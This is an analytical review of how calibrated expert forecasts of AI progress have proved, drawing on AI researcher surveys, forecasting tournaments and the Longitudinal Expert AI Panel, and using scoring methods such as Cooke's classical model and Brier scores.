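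Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, works out what correlated errors do to the score. They make large values of 2N · I more common, so well-calibrated experts look worse than they are. Calleo summarises the problem with a design effect, δ, which measures how much the correlations inflate the statistic on average. The effective number of questions is N/δ, and the simplest correction puts this number in place of N:

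C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2(N/δ) · I(s, p)).

If B's ten questions provide only as much evidence as four independent ones, the statistic falls from 12.45 to 4.98 and B's score rises from 0.006 to 0.17, so an analyst could no longer reject B's probabilities at the 5% level. A's score rises to 0.90. If the information scores stay the same, A's weight drops from 98% to 72% and B's rises from 2% to 28%.

Under Calleo's model, a correlation of a little over 0.4 between the expert's errors on every pair of questions is enough to make ten questions worth only about four. B's score stays below 0.05 only if the ten questions are worth more than about six. An analyst who can't estimate the correlation well can still report this threshold and let readers judge which side of it is more plausible.

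Asking more questions about the same trend makes the uncorrected score worse. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, the classical score fell below 0.05 for 14% of perfectly calibrated experts with ten questions and for 68% with a hundred. Those hundred questions provided only as much evidence as about 13 independent ones. If every pair of errors has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more evidence than about 15 independent ones.

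Cooke defends the independence requirement by arguing that users of the forecasts want it. An expert who sees the first few true values land outside the ranges might widen the later ones, but the user would prefer an expert who didn't need to. Calleo replies that even an ideal expert can fail the test. Someone who gives exactly the right range for each of ten benchmarks, given what anyone could have known, will still miss several at once if an unforeseeable breakthrough raises scores on all of them. Calleo has the better case if the aim is to judge whether an expert is calibrated, since calibration concerns how often each stated probability comes true, regardless of whether the misses occur together.

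An analyst can't learn from the correction why B was wrong. B may always underestimate progress, or may have given reasonable ranges just before an unusually fast year. Both explanations predict the same ten outcomes, and Calleo shows that one set of results can't fully distinguish them. The analyst needs evidence from outside the set, such as the results of B's forecasts in other years.

Calleo re-examined three past studies. The 21 questions in the study of political violence provided about as much evidence as 11 independent ones, the 18 on terrorism and conflict about as much as 13, and the 20 on oil and economic growth about as much as 11. Correcting for the correlations between questions raised the best-calibrated expert's score in the oil study from 0.011 to 0.107, though other reasonable assumptions about the correlations gave scores from 0.057 to 0.212. The correction did not change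 the conclusion about the political violence panel, because all 15 experts had scored below 0.001 and only one came near 0.05 afterwards.

Analysts can already make the simple correction in Excalibur, the standard software for the classical model, using a setting called calibration power that reduces the effective number of questions. Hanea and Nane advise using this setting only to compare studies with different numbers of questions. Calleo argues that analysts should estimate it from the data and report how they estimated it, which would make it harder to pick a value that favours a preferred expert.

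A fairer score doesn't necessarily produce better forecasts. In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights did about as well as the classical ones on new questions, or slightly worse, because the experts whom the classical score penalized too harshly were mostly miscalibrated anyway. The correction is therefore most useful for judging whether a particular expert was miscalibrated.

### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

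Many AI forecasts don't fit the four bins. A milestone that nobody has reached has no true date yet, so the analyst can't assign it to a bin. Forecasts about laws or company announcements are single probabilities. Hanea and Nane warn against mixing such yes-or-no questions with forecasts of quantities in one classical-model score. The version of the method for yes-or-no questions needs many more questions to give reliable results, and analysts have seldom used it.

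The usual alternatives are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For n forecasts with stated probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 or 0), the average Brier score is

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As a penalty, where lower is better, it is −ln(pᵢ) if the event happened and −ln(1 − pᵢ) if it did not. Both rules are strictly proper for each forecast, not just over a long run.

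The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for small probabilities, which are common in forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives an event a chance of one in 100, another gives it one in 10,000, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but the second expert's logarithmic penalty is twice the first's, at 9.2 compared with 4.6. A forecaster who said the event was impossible would get an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts could offset. Analysts who use the logarithmic score therefore often need a rule for stated probabilities of 0% and 100%, and they should set it before they see the outcomes.

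The logarithmic score is closely related to the classical model. If the analyst groups forecasts by stated probability, the average penalty splits into two parts. The first is the divergence I between the observed and stated frequencies in each group, which measures miscalibration. The second measures how unpredictable the outcomes are within each group. The two forecasters described earlier are both perfectly calibrated, so their penalties differ only in the second part. The average penalty is 0.50 for the one who gave all 100 events a 20% chance and 0.26 for the one who separated the likely events from the unlikely ones.

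Neither average can by itself tell an analyst whether a panel was miscalibrated, because hard questions produce poor scores even for perfect forecasters. A simple test compares the number of events that happened with the sum of their stated probabilities. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes a family of such tests, which Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid based on the differences between outcomes and forecasts. If the probabilities are right and the events are independent, the count has

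mean = Σ pᵢ and variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Suppose an expert gives ten events a 10% chance each and ten others a 30% chance each. The expected number of events is 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. If eight events happen, the stated probabilities were probably too low, because a calibrated expert would see eight or more only about 2.7% of the time.

*On Individual Risk* (2014) treats agreement between the overall frequency and the forecasts as a minimal sanity check, and it is easy to see why passing isn't enough. Consider an expert who gives ten events a 90% chance and ten others a 10% chance, and suppose half of each group happens. The expected count is 10 and so is the actual count, although the expert was wildly overconfident. Spiegelhalter's test catches this by comparing the expert's Brier score with the one to expect if the probabilities were right. In the formula given by *A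 comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the test statistic is

z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √[Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

A calibrated expert's z should usually lie between −2 and 2. This expert's Brier score is 0.41, compared with an expected score of 0.09, which gives a z of about 6.

Shared trends weaken these tests too. In the example with eight events, a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of outcomes would raise the standard deviation of the count from 1.7 to 3.7. Eight events would then be only about one standard deviation above the expected four, which is weak evidence against the expert. The problem is smaller if forecasters learn each result before making the next forecast, because they can then take the trend into account. They can't do this in a survey that asks for all its forecasts on one day, so one surprise can make the whole set inaccurate.

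## How surveys of AI researchers have held up

Scientists and journalists were predicting dates for human-level AI decades before anyone surveyed researchers about it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with advanced AI, had collected from the literature. Ninety-five gave a date for AI with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the year by which the chance reached 50% if it was given as probabilities.

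### The ninety-five early predictions

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing on this question. They also rejected a popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

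Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their database doesn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, which had "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. As a result, five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong later regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The samples are small, but they don't support the claim that all groups predict alike.

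The wide spread of dates and the cluster at around two decades remain after this correction, but neither measures calibration. All 95 predictions concern the same event, so the fifteen failures reflect a single fact, that human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. The most popular prediction of that period was 16 to 25 years away, which means 2026 to 2035 if counted from 2010, so events have hardly begun to test it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) later examined five well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. Such case studies can show where an argument went wrong, but famous predictions are a poor sample for estimating how often experts err.

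### The surveys and the date for HLMI

AI Impacts improved on this record by asking a defined group of researchers almost the same questions in every round. In 2016, 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences responded, 21% of those invited. In 2022, 738 responded, or 17%. For 2023, AI Impacts widened the invitation to six venues and offered each participant $50. It reports that invitations reached 18,459 working addresses and that 15% of the recipients responded. A further 1,580 researchers took part in December 2024. AI Impacts released those results only in September 2026, with a notice headed *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, after events had settled one of the most striking forecasts.

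Participants estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible and when AI could do particular tasks. The 2023 list had 39 tasks, 32 of them carried over from 2016 with minor edits. Each person saw only four, so each task received about 250 estimates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's estimates and averaged the curves. The "median year" in reports of these surveys is usually the year in which this average curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the median respondent's answer.

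With response rates this low, the people who answered might not represent the field. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to give people with strong views on risk less reason to volunteer. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so the published dates are probably slightly too late as a summary of the field's opinion. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. That would make the forecasts too early, but the largest known errors are forecasts that were too late.

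The pooled forecast in 2016 gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2061. That year moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first reported the 2022 figure as 2059 and described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years were the time between the two surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the year for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027, a much smaller change than in the year for a 50% chance.

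Two other surveys are hard to compare with this series. Zhang and colleagues surveyed some 300 researchers in 2019, using a different definition of HLMI, and found even odds by 2060. That date appears to match the results of the AI Impacts rounds before and after the survey, but *2022 expert survey on progress in AI* warns against comparing them directly. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a different group of experts with another definition and reported even odds around 2040–2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075.

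It is too early to score most of these HLMI forecasts. Respondents gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by the earliest dates, which were 2022 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2025 in the 2016 survey. Both dates passed without HLMI, but this is only weak evidence of calibration because most forecasts would have put the odds in that direction. The revisions offer some indirect evidence. Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something, but they should not be able to predict in which direction. The forecast shifted by 13 years in the year after the 2022 survey, having shifted by only one year in the previous six, which suggests that the 2022 respondents were behind the evidence. The larger shift could also be a reasonable response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released between the two surveys.

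### The milestones from 2016

The forecasts about tasks provide more evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that two milestones had been reached by the start of 2022, whereas the forecasts implied an average of 3.92. This gap does not clearly show an error, because if the milestones were independent, a perfectly calibrated panel would see two or fewer reached about one time in five.

Levermore's check of the same survey found an even closer match. He judged that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be met by early 2022, and that ten had been. If the milestones are independent, the standard deviation is at most about 2.5, so ten is well within the normal range. But Levermore's range for the true number went up to 15, which would be more than two standard deviations above nine and would suggest that the researchers had underestimated the pace of progress.

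The two checks produced different expected totals partly because they pooled the answers differently. Levermore used the median answers in the published table, while Zhang and colleagues worked from fitted curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the later data, reports that pooling by the median instead of the mean has a high impact on the numbers, but expresses very low confidence that it is an improvement.

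Levermore also calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the median forecasts. Making every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and making them earlier by the same factor worsened it to 0.29, so the dates as a whole were neither much too early nor much too late. But 0.21 is not an impressive score, because someone who knew only that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and so gave each one a 31% chance, would have scored the same. The researchers had a good sense of how many milestones AI would reach in five and a half years, but very little idea which ones.

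The table lists survey milestones whose outcomes are now reasonably clear, and a few that remain open or doubtful. The Atari and poker dates come from Zhang and colleagues' curves. The other dates from the 2016 survey come from its original report, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Milestone | Even odds by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Beat top poker players | mid-2021 | Done in July 2019 |
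| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Not done by then |
| 2016 | Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Done by 2023 |
| 2016 | Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | Done by 2023 |
| 2016 | Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Still open |
| 2016 | Beat the human benchmark on Atari games | late 2033 | Done in March 2020 |
| 2023 | Build a payment-processing site from scratch | 2028 | Feasible |
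| 2023 | Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | 2028 | Feasible |
| 2023 | Write a song that passes for a star's own | 2028 | Depends on who has to be fooled |
| 2023 | Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2045 | Done in 2026 |
| 2023 | Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |
| 2024 | The same | about 2054 | Done in September 2026 |

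For four of the 2016 rows, researchers gave even odds that AI would reach the milestone by 2026 or earlier. AI reached three of them in time and missed one, whereas a calibrated panel would expect two of each. The sample is tiny and consists of well-known examples, but the result is consistent with the two larger checks. Folding laundry is the clear case of a forecast that was too early, because in 2023, after the date forecast in 2016 had passed, researchers still placed it in the future.

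The early successes in the other rows don't by themselves show that the forecasts were too late, because of the counting bias explained earlier. To judge the 2023 forecasts properly, an analyst needs the probability that the pooled forecast gave each of the 39 tasks by the end of 2026, and a ruling on each task, including those AI still can't do. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so the probabilities can be calculated. The rulings will take more work because feasibility often has to be inferred. For example, building a payment site can count as feasible even if no company has launched one built by AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by April 2026 models could complete software tasks that take people about three hours, with 80% reliability, so the two programming milestones look likely to count as met.

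The 2023 forecast for HLMI reached 10% after four years and 50% after 24. If the forecasts for the two mathematics tasks rose along curves of the same shape, they implied roughly a 9% chance of publishable theorems by late 2026 and about a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize standing. Both events happened. Because a system that can solve a famous open problem can also prove publishable theorems, the chance of both was around 7%, rather than the one in 150 given by multiplying the two figures.

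### The mathematics forecast of December 2024

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, the longest forecast for any of the 39 tasks. The survey gave a Millennium Prize problem as an example. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and by the end of 2024 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

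Todd reports that in December 2024 the median estimate for when the task would be feasible was about 2054. AI solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecast would look too late even without the Navier–Stokes result. The task may have been feasible some months before the solution appeared, which would make the forecast slightly worse.

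The 28-year gap between the median forecast and the event is the wrong measure of the error, because it doesn't show how much probability respondents gave to an early success. On a curve shaped like the HLMI forecast, a median 30 years away implies about a 4% chance of success in the first 21 months. A 4% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. Still, one in 25 events with a 4% chance should happen, and this was the survey's most difficult task in a subject where AI then advanced exceptionally fast. Judging the whole survey by this question means selecting its most embarrassing one in hindsight.

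The change since the previous survey is harder to excuse. Twenty-seven years from 2023 is 2050, so if AI Impacts calculated both figures the same way, researchers pushed the date back by about four years between autumn 2023 and the end of 2024, even though AI had been getting better at mathematics. OpenAI announced o3's score of roughly 25% on FrontierMath in the month of the survey, though many respondents will have answered before they heard of it.

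There were reasonable grounds for doubt. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had distinguished progress through steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they can't. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. They observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be solved, and argued that any forecast would need much wider error bars.

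Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and took part in a later panel, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-class problem by December 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea. That expectation was reasonable but wrong. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". One correct bold prediction doesn't show that Schmidt was well calibrated, because judging that would also require counting his bold predictions that failed.

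### Why the recent forecasts were late

Question wording had large effects in these surveys. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as those who gave years for fixed probabilities. That difference is too small to explain the error in the mathematics forecast. If the wording that produced earlier dates had shortened the 30-year mathematics forecast in the same proportion as the pooled HLMI forecast, the date would still have been in the mid-2040s. Wording also can't explain changes between rounds, because AI Impacts kept it nearly constant.

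Another possibility is that AI researchers lack general forecasting skill, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge may be true of their respondents. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research which found that experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar tasks. Researchers who answer a questionnaire about 2050 get no such feedback. Inexperience could well explain why the 2016 respondents were so poor at predicting which milestones would come first. It is a less convincing explanation for why their predictions were too late, since inexperienced forecasters have no obvious reason to overestimate how long progress will take. Todd also found that superforecasters, who have the most forecasting practice, underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts did.

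Slow updating fits the evidence better. The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, despite large advances in language models. Even after ChatGPT, the average date for the 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier between 2022 and 2023, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers had noticed that the field was speeding up. In the 2016 survey, 65% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 11% said the reverse. Few seem to have applied that observation to their forecasts. Most respondents differ from one survey to the next, though, so the surveys show how opinion in the field moved but not how any individual reacted to news.

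Progress also sped up after 2024, which forecasters could not have been sure would happen. Todd attributes much of his own error to this. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged benchmark scores, which tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. People who see the first rise as two percentage points will expect the next step to be equally small.

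The timing of the errors supports this explanation. Forecasts from 2016 were about right when Levermore checked them against early 2022, and the serious misses concern events of 2025 and 2026. If researchers had always expected progress to be far too slow, the earlier check should have revealed it. But an acceleration does not fully excuse the errors, because a forecaster's probabilities should allow for a change of pace, and the mathematics forecast seems to have allowed very little for one. Most plausibly, the acceleration made the predicted dates too late, and researchers' slow updating made them later than they needed to be.

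### What the researchers got right

The 2016 respondents predicted the amount of progress over the next five or six years very well. They also correctly expected that AI would soon translate and write essays competently, though no system at the time could write a coherent page. The 2023 respondents gave all but a few of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and nothing since then suggests that these estimates were too high.

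In 2023, the pooled forecast of surveyed AI researchers gave only a 10% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2037. Todd notes that AI had still had no large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026. This is consistent with the forecast but is a weak test of it, because full automation could be technically near long before it shows up in employment figures.

Cautious forecasts have held up best for physical work. Researchers in 2023 estimated that AI was 17 years from being able to wire a new house, and respondents to earlier surveys had been too optimistic about laundry. Moving every forecast date earlier would improve the forecasts for mathematics but could easily make those for manual tasks worse. The error seems to differ by type of work, so adjusting the forecasts, or weighting the people who made them, requires separate calibration questions for software,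 mathematics and robotics.

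## How forecasting tournaments and standing panels have held up

AI researchers' late forecasts might reflect a lack of practice or effort, since surveys don't reward accuracy. Tournaments and standing panels can test that explanation because they pay for accuracy and recruit some participants for their forecasting records.

### The tournament after three years

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. By mid-2025 it could resolve 38 questions, on subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

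The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts who answered questions in their own fields. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate group by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

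Participants found it harder to beat simple rules than to beat the public. Individually, they did no better than a no-change rule, which forecasts that everything will stay as it is, or a rule that extends the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule scores very well on such questions, but it can never forecast a disaster. It would also have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose well above what participants expected. Accuracy across all 38 questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

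Much larger collections of forecasts have the same limitation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but their forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

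The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which would put it near the 84th percentile. There is only weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. These results are reasons to compare a panel's median with a plain trend line and to be wary of relying on a single member.

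### Four surprises in AI

Both groups underestimated AI on four prominent questions. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

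| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

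But the outcomes were closely related. Better language models raised scores on all these tests, so a forecaster who expected such models in 2022 would have done well on every question. If we treat the four outcomes as a single event, they provide only as much evidence as one typical question. The geometric mean of the ratios is 2.8, and the ratio of the groups' average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, is 2.5, so the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1. An observer who began undecided between the two groups would be over 98% confident in the experts' forecasts at odds of 65 to 1, but only about 75% confident at 3 to 1.

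The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. The three benchmarks all test how well a model handles written questions, and scores on them rose together as models improved. The Olympiad result is more likely to be a separate surprise, because it came later and relied on models trained to reason at length. Two independent surprises of average strength would give odds of about 8 to 1.

These odds compare the groups with each other, so they can't show whether either was miscalibrated. To test calibration, suppose each percentage is the chance a group gave to a result at least as high, or as early, as the actual one. A well-calibrated group's percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions. On four independent questions, a calibrated group would do as badly as the experts 13% of the time and as badly as the superforecasters 0.8% of the time, according to Fisher's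 method, a standard way of combining such percentages.

The experts' forecasts are therefore compatible with good calibration, although all four predicted slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters' forecasts are hard to reconcile with good calibration if the questions were independent. If the four outcomes reflected a single surprise, however, the superforecasters gave it a chance of about 10%, and its occurrence is only weak evidence that they were poorly calibrated. The Institute also chose these four results because they were striking, which probably makes both groups look worse than a full set of AI questions would.

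### Too much hope for hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were about 30 and 60 times too high.

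On both AI and climate, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A general tendency to underestimate new technology therefore can't explain these results. Adjusting every technology forecast towards faster progress to correct the AI errors would have made the climate forecasts worse. Superforecasters may rely more on how slowly most things change, which helps when a technology stalls but hurts when it takes off. The opposite errors on the two subjects may also help to explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

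The difference between the AI and climate forecasts resembles one within the surveys of AI researchers, who predicted progress in mathematics too late and laundry folding too early. A laboratory can raise a benchmark score by releasing a new model, whereas hydrogen and carbon-capture companies have to finance and build plants. Two climate questions are too few to establish a rule, but they justify checking a panel's bias separately in each subject.

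### One year ahead in the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey asked about a much shorter period, the year 2025. Its 421 respondents expected much faster AI progress than most experts did. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Some respondents added 80% credible ranges to their forecasts, so we can check their calibration as well as the accuracy of the medians.

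| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
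| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges (81.4%) contained the outcome. This almost exactly matches the respondents' stated confidence and is far better than most experts achieve in engineering studies. Adding revenue and public concern lowers the share to 77.5% (702 of 906).

The 906 ranges are repeated guesses at only seven numbers, so an unexpected result on one more benchmark could have changed the overall finding. Fewer than two in five of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. The OSWorld share may also predate Epoch AI's revision of that result. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that forecasters are always overconfident about AI.

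The nearly perfect median forecast on FrontierMath came partly from errors that cancelled out. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The later respondents had seen o3's leap and expected similar gains to follow.

Others reacted even more strongly. When 15 people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), their combined median forecast was 65.7%, with a 50% range from 52% to 78.5%, and the actual score fell well below that range. The analyst writing for Epoch AI had also expected the score to clearly exceed 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. People who follow AI closely can therefore overestimate its progress, at least for a few months after dramatic news.

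The respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some forecast a score near the practical maximum, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb. The many models Epoch AI has run on this benchmark have together solved 87% of its problems, slightly less than the respondents expected from a single system. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks, probably without checking what scores were possible.

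The revenue forecasts were the clearest failure. The outdated baseline explains only part of the error, and misreading the question explains little. Some respondents could have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole of 2025, which would be lower for a fast-growing company, but of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used annualised figures and only two clearly used the full year. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew about 4.8-fold in one year. Even respondents who expected HLMI within five years didn't foresee how quickly revenue from existing systems would grow.

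### The standing panel's first results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of informed opinion, because its organisers chose the experts for their standing in the field. It pays each expert $2,000 for a year of monthly surveys and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for most quantities, so the range between a well-calibrated expert's 25th and 75th percentiles should contain the true value half the time.

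The Institute does not seem to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet, but outsiders can already check a few forecasts. Each range in the table runs from the median of the experts' 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues caution against reading it as an ordinary confidence interval, and it may not match any one expert's range. The latest figures for FrontierMath in 2026 and for work hours come from Todd, who in October 2026 compared the panel's forecasts with events.

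| Forecast | Experts' median | Middle 50% range | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 23.3–41.3% | 40.7% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | 2.5–6.0% | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 51.6–93% | 94% by September 2026 |

Only the first two forecasts have come due, and both outcomes fell inside the experts' ranges. They were near the top, at roughly the 74th and 71st percentiles by linear interpolation between the stated points. If the forecasts were well calibrated, two independent outcomes would both land that high about one time in twelve, so this only hints that the experts were too cautious. The forecasts were also easy for this subject, since the panel made them in the second half of 2025, a few months before the deadline. The public's range for FrontierMath,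 20% to 35%, missed the outcome.

The FrontierMath score has already passed the top of the range in both later forecasts. When the panel answered, only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before that date.

All three FrontierMath forecasts concern one series of scores, and checking forecasts before their deadlines can expose only those that were too low, so we shouldn't add these misses to the tally and conclude that the experts got two out of four. For example, the median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. Superforecasters expected 2% and 8%. If the experts were too optimistic, we will find out only after 2027 ends.

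The forecast about work is also hard to score because its baseline changed. The organisers told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in 2024, but the researchers behind that estimate later revised it to a range whose midpoint is 4.1%. The experts' median forecast of 4% was therefore double the figure they were given, but no higher than the revised midpoint. If the 5.7% figure belongs to the same series, actual growth was about 40%, so the experts overestimated growth even though they underestimated the level of use. A score for the level alone would wrongly suggest that they expected too little growth.

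### Forecasts that events overtook

The fourth wave of the panel, in November and December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the organisers acknowledged that the median expert had probably forecast far too low. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

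A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the earlier leaders had solved one each, though not all the same one. Luck matters with so few problems. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time, and when a question is about the best score of any model, one lucky model can determine the answer. But luck is a poor explanation for a score of 53%, because the same model would solve eight or more of the 15 problems less than once in 200 attempts.

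In the eighth wave, panellists forecast the 80% time horizon of AI models, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of software task, based on how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes four times out of five. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. By October, Todd thought 6 hours by the end of the year looked on track.

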